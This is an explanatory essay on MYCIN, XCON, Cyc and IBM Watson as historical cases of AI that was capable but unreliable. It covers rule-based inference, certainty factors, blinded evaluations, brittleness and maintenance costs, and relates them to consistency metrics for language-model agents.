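# Expert systems and IBM Watson Health as precedents for capable but unreliable AI

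## Capability, reliability and how expert systems worked

An expert system is a computer program that applies specialists' knowledge, written mostly as if-then rules, to problems in one field. Researchers developed the approach in the 1960s and 1970s, and interest boomed in the 1980s. One of the best-known examples, MYCIN, came from Stanford University and advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, reported that it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial disease, provided people used it as intended. However, it had never gone into routine use.

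Something similar happened a generation later with Watson, IBM's question-answering computer. In 2011 Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. *IBM Watson* (2017), a post on the medical blog Respectful Insolence, recounts that IBM then announced the machine would revolutionize cancer treatment by digesting the thousands of oncology studies published each year. Senior managers and the media claimed that its diagnostic abilities would soon surpass those of the sharpest doctors, according to a business-school case by Vuori (2023). By September 2017 the health-news outlet STAT had reported that Watson was falling well short of the promises. In both episodes a machine did what had looked like the hard part but did not lead to the dependable tool people expected.

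People now disagree about whether language-model agents will follow the same course as MYCIN and Watson. In these agents, a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. AI gains decisive power over people within a few years in fast-takeover scenarios, while in slow-diffusion scenarios its effects take decades to arrive because adoption, reliability and institutions limit the pace. MYCIN and Watson are mostly of historical interest if capable systems quickly become reliable, but if the gap between capability and reliability can last for years, they show how. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, sees such a gap in medicine today, and Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, looks for similarities and differences between the expert-systems boom and the present one.

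### Two agents with the same score

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and is usually measured by a test score. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the system performs in use, and how bad its failures are. A system can score well and still be unreliable, even when the score was calculated correctly.

Suppose a firm tries two agents on the same 100 customer requests. Agent A solves 80 of them every time and fails the other 20 every time. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each request on every run, regardless of earlier runs. Both solve 80% of requests on average, so the firm can hardly tell them apart by going through the list once.

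Suppose the firm now goes through the list five times. A solves the same 80 requests on every run. B's chance of getting a given request right all five times is 0.8^5, or 0.328, so it gets only about 33 of the 100 requests right every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a measure of this consistency called pass^k ("pass hat k"), which is the chance that all of k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If θ is the chance of success on a single run of a task, pass^k for that task is θ^k. An older measure from code generation, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds, or 1 − (1 − θ)^k.

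| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on one run | 80% | 80% |
| Right on all five runs (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| Right on at least one of five runs (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |

B does much better in the bottom row. It can do practically everything on the list, but not every time. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another agent benchmark, likewise interprets a large gap between the two measures as a sign that a model can sometimes complete a task, but not consistently.

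Which agent is more useful depends on whether anyone can easily check the work. If the task is to write code and automatic tests exist, a programmer can run B five times and keep a version that passes. For a yes-or-no question, taking the majority of five answers would raise B's accuracy from 80% to about 94%, if its errors are independent. Neither method helps much when the agent acts on the world, because running B again does not undo a mistake such as a refund to the wrong customer.

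With A, the firm learns after a few trials which 20 requests go wrong, gives those to its staff and leaves the other 80 to the machine. No such list exists for B, so somebody has to check every answer, which for some tasks takes about as much effort as doing the work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They say that targeted repairs and sensible guardrails are possible when failures occur on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not when they vary from run to run. They add that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output, and still be unacceptable when it works alone.

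However, the planning argument assumes that the firm can find out which 80 requests A handles and that next month's requests will look like this month's. Passing five trials out of five is weak evidence that A handles a request, because about a third of B's requests do the same. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that even an unbroken string of successes does not establish a true success rate of 100%. More trials give stronger evidence. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, uses 20 trials for each of its 507 tasks, and a request of B's kind would pass all 20 only about 1% of the time.

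An agent that never fails is consistent by definition, so the distinction between capability and reliability might fade as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent with perfect accuracy, but they argue that current agents fall short of that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tests as capabilities grow. For an imperfect agent, much depends on how often the task recurs. An agent like B with a 99% success rate gets five runs in a row right 95% of the time, which many firms would accept, but it gets a hundred in a row right only 37% of the time.

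Repeated runs measure only consistency. Rabanser and colleagues draw on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to add three more parts of reliability: robustness (whether performance survives a reworded request or a faulty tool), predictability (whether the system's stated confidence tracks its success) and safety (limits on the harm a failure does). Engineers have long defined reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated length of time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this definition fits language-model agents yet, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what range of demands an agent will meet, or what its operating conditions are.

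### Brittleness

Expert systems were consistent. Like agent A, they reached the same conclusion every time they applied the same rules to the same facts. Their weakness was that nobody had identified which requests they would get wrong.

McCarthy described this weakness in 1984 by calling expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers originally had in mind and usually do not recognize their own limitations. A program built for one set of diseases is therefore hard to expand to cover another. Users may also receive an ordinary-looking answer to a question the program was never fit to handle, as when MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else for a case of cholera. A program that was only hard to extend would be inconvenient but could still be safe, since it would stop at its boundary. With both defects, a system fails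 outside its planned scope and usually gives no sign that the case is beyond it.

McCarthy traced both parts to a lack of common sense, the ordinary knowledge and ability that nearly everyone has. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well without it if the user had common sense and understood the program's limitations. So some of the reliability had to come from the physician using the program, and testing its recommendations alone would not show how much.

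### Rules, facts and the inference engine

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account of the project by its builders, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the program's knowledge of its subject. In MYCIN and similar systems, this is mostly a rule base, a collection of if-then statements. The inference engine is the general procedure that selects rules, tests them and draws their conclusions. The system also uses the facts of the case, which change with every patient.

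A typical rule appears in van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. It is number 36 in a set that grew to about 500, and in plain words it runs as follows:

*If* the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) *and* rod-shaped *and* anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), *then* there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

Suppose a laboratory has grown an organism from a patient's blood, and the program must identify it. The engine starts from that goal, retrieves the rules whose conclusions bear on identity, including rule 36, and tests their conditions. Suppose the facts of the case include the stain and the shape, but nothing about oxygen. The engine makes the missing fact a new goal and searches for rules that could supply it. If none can, it prompts the physician for it. If the physician answers "anaerobic", all three conditions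 of rule 36 hold, the rule fires, and the program adds an entry to the facts of the case: identity *Bacteroides*, 0.6. If the physician doesn't know, the engine skips the rule.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that measures how strongly a statement is believed. Certainty factors are loosely based on probability theory but are not conditional probabilities. A set of conditions takes the lowest certainty factor among them, so if the physician had given the third fact a 0.7, the conclusion's certainty factor would have dropped to 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42.

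This way of working from a goal back to the facts is called backward chaining. Forward chaining starts from the facts. Given the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", and the fact A, a forward-chaining engine derives B and then C. A backward-chaining engine starts with C, finds that B would establish it and that A would establish B, and then asks whether A is true. Both use the same logic, but backward chaining asks only questions that bear on the goal, which matters when a busy doctor has to answer them.

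Changing a single fact can change which rule applies. If the same Gram-negative rod is aerobic, rule 36 fails. Rule 37, described in *Details of the Consultation System*, then applies if the organism's identity is still uncertain, and it yields a conclusion about the organism's class with a strength of 0.8.

Separating the rules from the engine had advantages. Van Melle notes that the builders could add, delete or change a single rule without drastically affecting the rest, and that a physician who typed WHY in answer to a question would see the rule behind it. The separation also makes brittleness easier to understand. The engine works only from the rules and the facts, so a fact that no rule mentions cannot alter the result, even if its importance would be obvious to a nurse. The system also doesn't check whether the patient falls within the range the experts had in mind, unless somebody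 has written a rule for that.

### Knowledge engineering

The rules in an expert system came from specialists, and builders called the work of extracting them knowledge engineering. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum coined the term as a simpler version of a colleague's "epistemological engineering". Van Melle explains that a medical expert usually stated a piece of knowledge in English and a programmer turned it into a rule in the programming language LISP.

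Getting knowledge out of experts was difficult. Feigenbaum (1977) observed in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* that much of what experts know consists of good guesses and good practice, and that they know more than they are aware of knowing. Engineers therefore worked through many specific cases with them. For PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests at a San Francisco hospital, the engineers and an expert lung physiologist drew 55 rules from 100 cases chosen to span the variety of disease. They added rules as they went and tested them on further cases. The physiologist was sometimes surprised, and sometimes frustrated, by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the existing rules.

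Building PUFF took less than 50 hours of interaction with the expert and under 20 weeks of engineering effort, partly because the team reused MYCIN's inference engine with the infectious-disease rules removed. On 150 new cases, its diagnoses agreed with expert diagnoses between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how closely the severity had to match. This result shows impressive capability but has little bearing on brittleness, because the cases were within the job the team had built the program to do.

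Larger systems took far longer to build. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, a review of actual projects, estimated that a large system fit for field use took tens of worker-years. They advised engineers to watch experts solve problems instead of just asking them how, because textbooks leave out the messy details, and to consult several experts, because relying on one can leave blind spots. A suitable task would take an expert an hour or two. Common sense was a "tar pit" to avoid. McCarthy regarded it as the key problem facing artificial intelligence, but Bobrow and colleagues were writing for people who had to deliver a working product, and mostly recommended choosing problems that did not need it.

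They also made the knowledge engineer responsible for defining when the knowledge stops applying. In practice, they noted, the written rules often did not specify those limits, which is how the second half of McCarthy's complaint appeared to people building the systems. The rules also needed upkeep after delivery as the field changed, and some projects stopped abruptly when their owners belatedly assessed what that would cost.

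Developers train a language model on a huge body of text instead of giving it written rules, and the same model can then serve many purposes, according to Communications of the ACM. The model usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent built on it can solve a request on one run and fail the identical request on the next, as agent B does.

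## MYCIN: specialist-level test results and no clinical use

### One consultation

In late January 1977 a 34-year-old man in hospital at Stanford developed signs of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. His doctors treated him without MYCIN, but the program's builders used his case as a demonstration, and *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces all 43 of the program's questions. The first questions covered his name, age, sex and race, and the next covered laboratory cultures. Results were still pending for one sample of spinal fluid, and nobody had seen an organism in it under the microscope. The program therefore had to infer the cause from the rest of his condition, so other questions covered headaches, rashes, tuberculosis risks, blood counts, past operations and burns.

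All of these questions serve rule 92, which the builders called the goal rule. Under this rule, if an organism requires treatment and the program has also considered organisms that no culture has grown, the program lists the drugs likely to work and chooses the best. A consultation is the attempt to apply this rule to a patient. *Details of the Consultation System* describes the first steps. To establish whether any organism requires treatment, the program retrieves rule 90, under which an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease. Significance depends on further rules, such as rule 38, which treats an organism as probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. The program then needs the site of the culture, and since no rule can work out where a sample came from, it asks the doctor. For laboratory results, it asks the doctor first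 and tries its rules only if the doctor doesn't know.

The user could trace this chain back. Question 35 was whether the man had caught his meningitis in hospital, and the user typed WHY. The program printed rule 545 and listed five conditions that already held: the infection was meningitis, the stain showed no organisms, the infection was bacterial, the patient had no history of neurosurgery, and he was more than ten days old. If he had also caught it in hospital, the rule would supply evidence for several organisms, including *E. coli* at 0.75 and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* at 0.5. The user then asked HOW the program had concluded that the infection was bacterial, and it listed seven rules. At a later question about burns, typing WHY twice took the user back to rule 92.

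In the end the program named four organisms to treat, all "from clinical evidence only", and recommended ampicillin with gentamicin in doses calculated from the man's weight. When the user ruled out ampicillin, it proposed gentamicin with penicillin and compared the two plans drug by drug.

### How the program combined evidence

Several rules often support the same conclusion. If two of them do so with certainty factors X and Y, both positive, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the combined factor as

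X + Y(1 − X).

Two rules of strength 0.6 and 0.5 that support the same conclusion combine to give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8. The first rule leaves the conclusion 0.4 short of certainty, and the second closes half of that gap. A third rule of strength 0.5 would raise the total to 0.9. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total can't rise above 1. MYCIN treated a value as known only if its certainty factor was above 0.2.

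In the Stanford case, the typescript gives rule 545's support for *E. coli* as 0.74 instead of the full 0.75. The factor for a bacterial infection had reached only 0.98 after the seven listed rules, and 0.75 × 0.98 rounds to 0.74.

The builders knew the formula had weaknesses. Weak evidence adds up quickly: ten rules of strength 0.2 give a combined factor of about 0.89. Two rules that draw on overlapping facts count the same evidence twice, and the people writing the rules had to notice this and correct for it. Contrary evidence caused a worse problem. Until about 1977, the program subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total in favour. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total in favour to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would cancel them all by cutting the result to 0.199, just under the threshold. The builders changed the calculation for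 mixed evidence so that the program divided the sum of the two factors, one positive and one negative, by 1 minus the smaller of their absolute values. The same case then gave 0.199/0.2, or about 0.99.

MYCIN's drug recommendations depended little on the exact values of its certainty factors, according to a 1979 experiment by two members of the project, William Clancey and Greg Cooper. They reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the recommended drugs stayed the same in all ten cases. With steps of 0.5, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the drugs changed in only three, probably because one drug works against many organisms. MYCIN's builders accepted that their method would have been harder to trust if the system had needed to pick a single best diagnosis. Certainty factors nevertheless became the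 standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article.

### The blinded evaluation

The team tested MYCIN formally three times. In the first two tests, on bacterial infections of the blood, specialists approved of about 75% of its advice. *The Problem of Evaluation* records that this disappointed the builders, who had wanted a majority of experts to approve in at least 90% of cases before any clinical use. They also did not know what a human expert would have scored. The judges knew that they were assessing a computer, and some seemed to judge it more strictly than they would a colleague.

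For the third test, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, concealed which prescriptions came from MYCIN and which came from people. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten diagnostically challenging past cases of meningitis from a county hospital, including at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous disease. Five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student read a written summary of each case and prescribed treatment, with no time limit and any textbooks they liked. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription.

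Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. They rated each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases accepted by at least five of eight judges | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
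|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Five faculty members, mean | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first without prescribing drugs indiscriminately. The hospital's own doctors also covered every organism, but they used two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and one drug or none would have been enough in six of those.

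The result is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the Stanford specialists on these cases, but weak evidence that it prescribed better. MYCIN beat the highest-rated faculty member by two ratings out of 80. Each patient accounted for eight ratings, or ten percentage points, which is slightly more than MYCIN's lead over the faculty average. A different choice of patients could therefore have changed the order. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but these included a student who scored 30%.

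The judges often disagreed with one another, so a score of 65% also doesn't mean that MYCIN was wrong a third of the time. In the three cases where it failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while many judges wanted a different pair of drugs or a second drug as well. In one of these cases, four of the eight judges had also chosen penicillin. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student, reanalysed the data and found that two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. He also scored the judges' own prescriptions against one another's opinions. They averaged about 70%, and half of the judges did better than MYCIN. The judges may have had an advantage, because they could have looked through the ten prescriptions before writing their own.

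Yu and colleagues wrote that the data "demonstrate the program's reliability", but they had measured its capability. Every case lay within the scope of the rules, as in the test of PUFF, the lung program. Somebody had already examined the patients and summarised the relevant findings, and no busy doctor had to answer the program's questions at a bedside. No patient received treatment on MYCIN's advice, so the test could not show whether patients would do better with it. Yu and colleagues called the small number of cases the study's main limitation, but added that the program had also done well in less formal testing on several hundred others. They left the program's acceptability to doctors, its effect on patient care, its cost and its legal position for later work.

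*The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine steps from the design of an expert system to its general release. MYCIN got as far as the fourth, a structured test of performance. It did not reach the fifth, a test of whether the intended users accept the system, or the sixth, extended use in a trial setting.

### Failures outside the intended cases

The best-known examples of MYCIN's brittleness come from McCarthy, who gave the program cases its builders had not planned for. For a patient with cholera, it recommended only an antibiotic. McCarthy presumed that the drug would kill the bacteria, but thought the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

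The rules could not represent this danger. They led from facts about the patient to a list of drugs, and as McCarthy points out in *Common Sense Knowledge*, a part of the same lecture, the program did not predict what a treatment would do. The specialists who supplied the rules had considered the effects of the drugs, but only their conclusions went into the rule base. Cholera kills through loss of fluid, which continues while the antibiotic is working. To represent this danger, a program must track both processes at once, and McCarthy considered finding a convenient way to express such knowledge a major unsolved problem for the whole field.

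The builders could have added a rule that cholera patients need fluids. That would have fixed the cholera case, but not the next disease in which something other than the infection kills the patient first. They did make some repairs of this kind. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the concluding chapter of their book on the project, describes a rule that a male patient is not pregnant, which they added so that the program would not look stupid by asking pointless questions.

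McCarthy then told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, and the program accepted it. The pregnancy rule didn't prevent this because it determined only whether the patient was pregnant, not where a sample could come from. MYCIN checked each answer against the answers it expected to that question, but it didn't check answers against one another unless somebody had written a rule to do so. In the Stanford typescript, the program corrects "MAEL" to "MALE", which shows that its builders had expected typing errors. They described McCarthy's entry as malicious, but admitted that users without medical training, including one of the builders, had made similar errors out of ignorance.

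New bacteria caused a different kind of failure. Researchers identified the organism behind Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and according to McCarthy, the program displayed "unrecognized response" for unfamiliar bacteria. MYCIN chose its diagnoses from a fixed list of 120 organisms. If a doctor typed a name that was not on the list, the program checked for a synonym, then for a spelling mistake, then displayed some sample answers and asked again. This is less dangerous than the cholera advice because the doctor can see that something is wrong. But if the doctor gave up and typed "unknown", the program would have gone back to its rules, which could only suggest organisms from the same list.

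McCarthy did not think such failures made the program useless, because a physician with a cholera patient would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. He suspected that the worry about misleading doctors came partly from programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots. But he allowed that a program might need some common sense to be useful even in a field this narrow.

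His concession is convincing for cholera, where any doctor would notice the gap, but less so for subtler mistakes. Yu and colleagues expected MYCIN to be most valuable to doctors with limited experience of a particular infection, and those doctors would be the least able to tell when its advice about that infection was wrong. Nobody found out how often bad advice would go unnoticed, because MYCIN was never used on the wards.

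MYCIN's printed explanations were supposed to help with this, since a doctor could read the rule behind a question and reject it. But a rule doesn't include its own justification. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) describes trying to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Rule 543 links steroid treatment in a patient with bacterial meningitis to three likely organisms. The program could display the rule but couldn't justify it to a student, because it held no information about why steroids matter. Clancey observes that an expert can break a rule in an unusual case because the expert can reason about its justification. MYCIN couldn't do this, and its explanations gave doctors little help in deciding when to break a rule.

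### Why the ward trial never happened

The builders intended from the start to install and test MYCIN on hospital wards, but they never ran the trial. They retired the infectious-disease rules in 1978, a year before the results of the blinded test appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives the reasons, most of which had little to do with the quality of the advice.

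A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions, and the number rose as the team added rules. Few physicians wanted to type that many answers, or to type at all. They preferred to telephone a specialist. A doctor who already knew the decisive fact had to wait for the relevant question, because MYCIN did not accept volunteered information. Some questions were about results stored on other computers in the same building. The team was willing to run cables between the machines but could not justify the expense for a research program.

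MYCIN also needed hardware that hospitals didn't have. It ran in a version of LISP on large laboratory computers, and nobody on the team was keen to rewrite it for smaller ones. Clinical funding agencies wanted finished programs and seemed to believe that copying sentences out of textbooks would produce clinical expertise. After an initial three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, the team found money only for the artificial-intelligence side of the work, and by 1977 its medical collaborators were moving on.

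Doctors had their own reasons for caution. A physician who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be legally negligent, and the builders' survey confirmed that physicians would trust a program only if it could explain its reasoning. Professional pride also played a part, because the design made the machine the expert and the doctor the person asking for help. The doctors at Stanford's teaching hospital either did not need help with antibiotics or did not want it, so the team ended up designing for physicians outside universities, whom it did not meet day to day.

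Maintaining MYCIN's rules would have become a problem later. One of the system's strengths in the blinded test was that its rules were up to date. In one case they included a drug combination that had so far appeared only in recent specialist journals. Keeping that advantage would have required somebody to keep reading the journals and updating the rules. Clancey found that people who had not written the rules had difficulty modifying them, partly because the reasons for the order and choice of conditions had been left out.

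These obstacles are distinct from brittleness. Even if MYCIN's rules had covered every disease perfectly, a doctor would still have faced a long session at a keyboard and needed a machine that the hospital did not own. A cable to the laboratory's computer would have saved a lot of typing but would not have helped the cholera patient. The program's narrow scope connects the two problems. The builders judged that MYCIN would not have been cost-effective for areas as small as meningitis and blood infections, but widening it would have required more rules, more questions and more upkeep.

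The experts McCarthy consulted disagreed about which problem was decisive. He asked whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors on cassettes for their microcomputers. Some said yes, as long as someone kept its information current. Others said it was not close to usable except in experiments, because it could not recognize cases beyond its limits. This brittleness might well have kept MYCIN out of hospitals even if the team had solved every other problem, but the project ended before the program was tried on a ward.

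The builders' later work supports their explanation. PUFF took data directly from the measuring instruments. For ONCOCIN, a successor to MYCIN, they chose a medical task in which doctors already recorded patient data on a flow sheet, and they replaced the full keyboard with a special keypad. They also tried letting the doctor propose a plan first, with the program interrupting only if the plan was significantly worse than its own. They reported that physicians could be motivated to use such a system in a carefully selected setting. They wrote that, in retrospect, they had been "naive" to assume with MYCIN that a documented medical need and a high-performing program would be enough for doctors to adopt it.

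### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Better keypads and data links could deal with many of the practical obstacles, but they did not make MYCIN less brittle. McCarthy doubted that adding more rules like MYCIN's would fix this. His example in *Common Sense Knowledge* is the fact that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain a noise or a silence, and can also work out that a dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel. An if-then rule captures such a fact only as one step in a particular procedure, so a programmer would have to write a new rule for each use.

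In 1984, the year of McCarthy's lecture, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the most ambitious attempt to supply the missing knowledge. His project, Cyc, was meant to record the everyday facts that encyclopedias leave out because readers already know them. Its staff entered these facts by hand in a formal language based on logic, so that an inference engine could use the same statement for many purposes. They divided the statements into contexts, since a statement can be true in one context and false in another. Lenat hoped that expert systems could fall back on this shared knowledge when faced with cases outside their specialties, and that Cyc would eventually contain enough to learn more by reading. Over decades, the project produced millions of statements and some commercial and government applications, but it never provided a general common sense that expert systems and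 other programs could rely on.

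## XCON and the commercial expert systems of the 1980s

While Cyc's staff were writing down common sense, companies were building expert systems for jobs that needed very little of it. The best known of these programs checked and completed orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer manufacturer. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University created it as R1, and Digital renamed it XCON. Unlike MYCIN, it went into daily use, so its record shows what it took to keep an expert system accurate once people depended on it.

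### The configuration task

Digital let customers choose the components of their computers. In 1979 its VAX-11/780 had about 420 supported components, and a typical system contained about 90 of them. Most systems were one of a kind. Some orders lacked an essential part, and others combined parts that would not work together. Technical editors in Digital's factories checked each order and drew the diagrams that technicians followed to assemble the machine. The work was slow, and Digital had tried three times to automate it with conventional programs. Bobrow and colleagues blame those failures partly on the programming methods, which made it hard to see how the pieces of a program interacted or to add knowledge later.

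XCON took a customer's order, added or substituted parts where necessary, and worked out where everything went in the cabinets. One of its rules, which McDermott translates into English in *The Formative Years*, has eight conditions. Shortened and in plain words, it runs as follows:

*If* the current job is plugging modules into the computer's boxes, *and* the next module connects several terminals, *and* it has no panel space yet, *and* a suitable board has enough free slots for it, *then* start checking whether there is panel space.

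This rule tells the program what to do next, whereas most of MYCIN's rules drew conclusions about a patient. XCON chained forward from the parts on the order and did not have to question anyone. When several rules applied at once, the engine could prefer the one that matched more of the facts, on the assumption that somebody had written it for that situation. A programmer could therefore handle an exception by adding a more specific rule, without changing the general one.

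With enough knowledge at each step, XCON could place the components in an order that never forced it to go back. McDermott had expected that it would need to propose arrangements, test them and discard the bad ones. A typical run took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each.

The choice of machine was lucky. Digital's older PDP-11 range had more than ten times as many components, and the constraints on combining them were more ambiguous. McDermott thought Digital would probably never have adopted a program for the PDP-11, although configuring PDP-11s was the company's bigger problem at the time.

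### From prototype to factory

Digital would not pay for the work until it had seen a working program. McDermott built a prototype of about 250 rules in three person-months, and by April 1979 it could configure simple orders correctly. He guessed from its mistakes on harder orders that it had about half the knowledge it needed. His estimate of the time required became a commitment to deliver, by the end of September, a program that configured at least 75% of orders correctly and was easy to fix when it got one wrong.

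McDermott extended the program much as the builders of PUFF had extended theirs. The program configured an order, experts looked for mistakes, and each mistake reminded them of related cases they had not thought to mention. By September there were 750 rules, three times the original number instead of twice. McDermott said that the program needed "twice as much knowledge to deal with special situations" as for the basic task. The prototype had looked half finished when it was only a third finished, because the rules for ordinary orders were written first.

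In October and November 1979, Digital tested the program on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts spent eight hours checking the first configuration, two hours on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned details finer than the human editors worked out. The experts expected the program to do better than people, whose attention lapses. Digital put it into regular use in January 1980 and expected it to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon.

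Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders. The reports fell roughly evenly into five groups: a wrong component description in the database, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a data entry error, and a misunderstanding by the person reporting. The program's own knowledge was therefore at fault in about three-fifths of the reports, or about 24% of orders if no order generated more than one report.

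The validation's 12 mistakes in 50 orders also come to 24%, if each mistake fell on a different order. The match is partly luck, because Carnegie Mellon had rewritten the program in the meantime, orders had become more complex, and the factory staff may have missed things that the six experts would have caught. Still, the test seems to have measured the program fairly well. The error was to expect that a few repairs would soon raise its accuracy above 90%, because fixing how it handled one special situation did little to help with the next. McDermott thought the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders and was still "very inexperienced".

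Another complaint concerned a feature that worked as designed. About 20% of the orders reaching the factory were incomplete, and XCON filled in the missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a factory manager said that this made it less helpful. The factory normally assembled what it could without additions and asked the customer about the rest, but nobody could assemble a partial system from diagrams of a complete one. The diagrams were correct, so checking them for errors would not have revealed the problem. The developers changed the program to configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without.

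According to Bobrow and colleagues, Digital almost cancelled the project three times, because the word "expert" had encouraged very high expectations and the program kept making mistakes. McDermott credited its survival to a few committed sponsors, who worked hard to keep people from counting on more than it could deliver. It must also have helped that a technical editor at the factory became the program's "supervisor" and checked its diagrams before technicians used them. Many errors were therefore corrected before they led to a wrongly built computer. The developers also learned from the error reports which rules to change, while MYCIN's developers had no comparable supply of corrections.

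McDermott did not expect the errors to stop. He worried that the program's supporters at Digital thought of it as ordinary software, which programmers can finish and debug completely, when it was more like a human expert, who continues to make occasional mistakes. He wondered whether any large corporation would be emotionally prepared to give much responsibility to programs it knew to be fallible.

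### What Digital gained

By 1986 XCON was configuring over 97% of Digital's VAX-11 orders and had expanded to the PDP-11 range. The 97% is the share of orders it handled, not its accuracy rate, but Bobrow and colleagues add that configurations had become more accurate and took much less time. These improvements mattered financially because customers paid only once their machines worked, and a missing part could delay an installation. XCON's configurations were also more uniform than the technical editors', which allowed Digital to fine-tune its factory. The editors handled more orders and, according to the same review, were more satisfied because they could concentrate on the interesting ones.

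Digital claimed that XCON saved it around $40 million a year by reducing the cost of order errors, according to a course text from the University of Auckland. Bobrow and colleagues had heard that the system repaid its development cost every few months, which is consistent with that figure. By 1986 Digital and its partners had put more than 50 person-years into XCON. At an assumed $150,000 per person-year, including overheads, 50 person-years would cost $7.5 million, which savings of $40 million a year would cover in a little over two months. But both claims probably came from Digital, which had reason to advertise XCON because it also sold computers to companies building expert systems. Even if the true saving was several times smaller, XCON would still have been a good investment.

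### The cost of upkeep

The first version of XCON that reached Digital in 1980 needed continuing maintenance. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a member of Digital's staff, describes how a group of engineers took it over. Most of them were not experts in artificial intelligence, and none knew the programming language. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain the program themselves. Digital then repeated the process with XSEL, a related program that helped sales staff choose components, because the people maintaining XCON had no time for a second system. The company eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

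By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, as Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. The number had grown as follows:

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
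| 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

Changing half of the 6,200 rules each year meant changing 3,100, or about 60 a week. In 1980 Digital had planned for five people to maintain and develop the program. With a team that size, each person would have had to change 12 rules a week and make sure that every change worked with the other 6,000 or so rules. The rule base grew by an average of about 16 rules a week between the end of 1980 and 1987, so most of the changes in 1987 were probably revisions to existing rules.

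If Digital had stopped updating XCON, around 260 of its rules, or 4%, would have been out of date after a month. Many of those would have concerned new products, and orders for older machines would have gone through as before. But each order took about 1,000 steps, so a few outdated rules could have affected many orders.

Some of the growth came from giving the program more to do. According to Bobrow and colleagues, about 35% of the roughly 2,500 rules that Digital added to the original system dealt with new types of computer. About 15% extended the task, for example to the layout of cabinets on the customer's floor. The remaining half refined what the program already did. Seven years after the prototype, the special situations that had surprised McDermott still required work.

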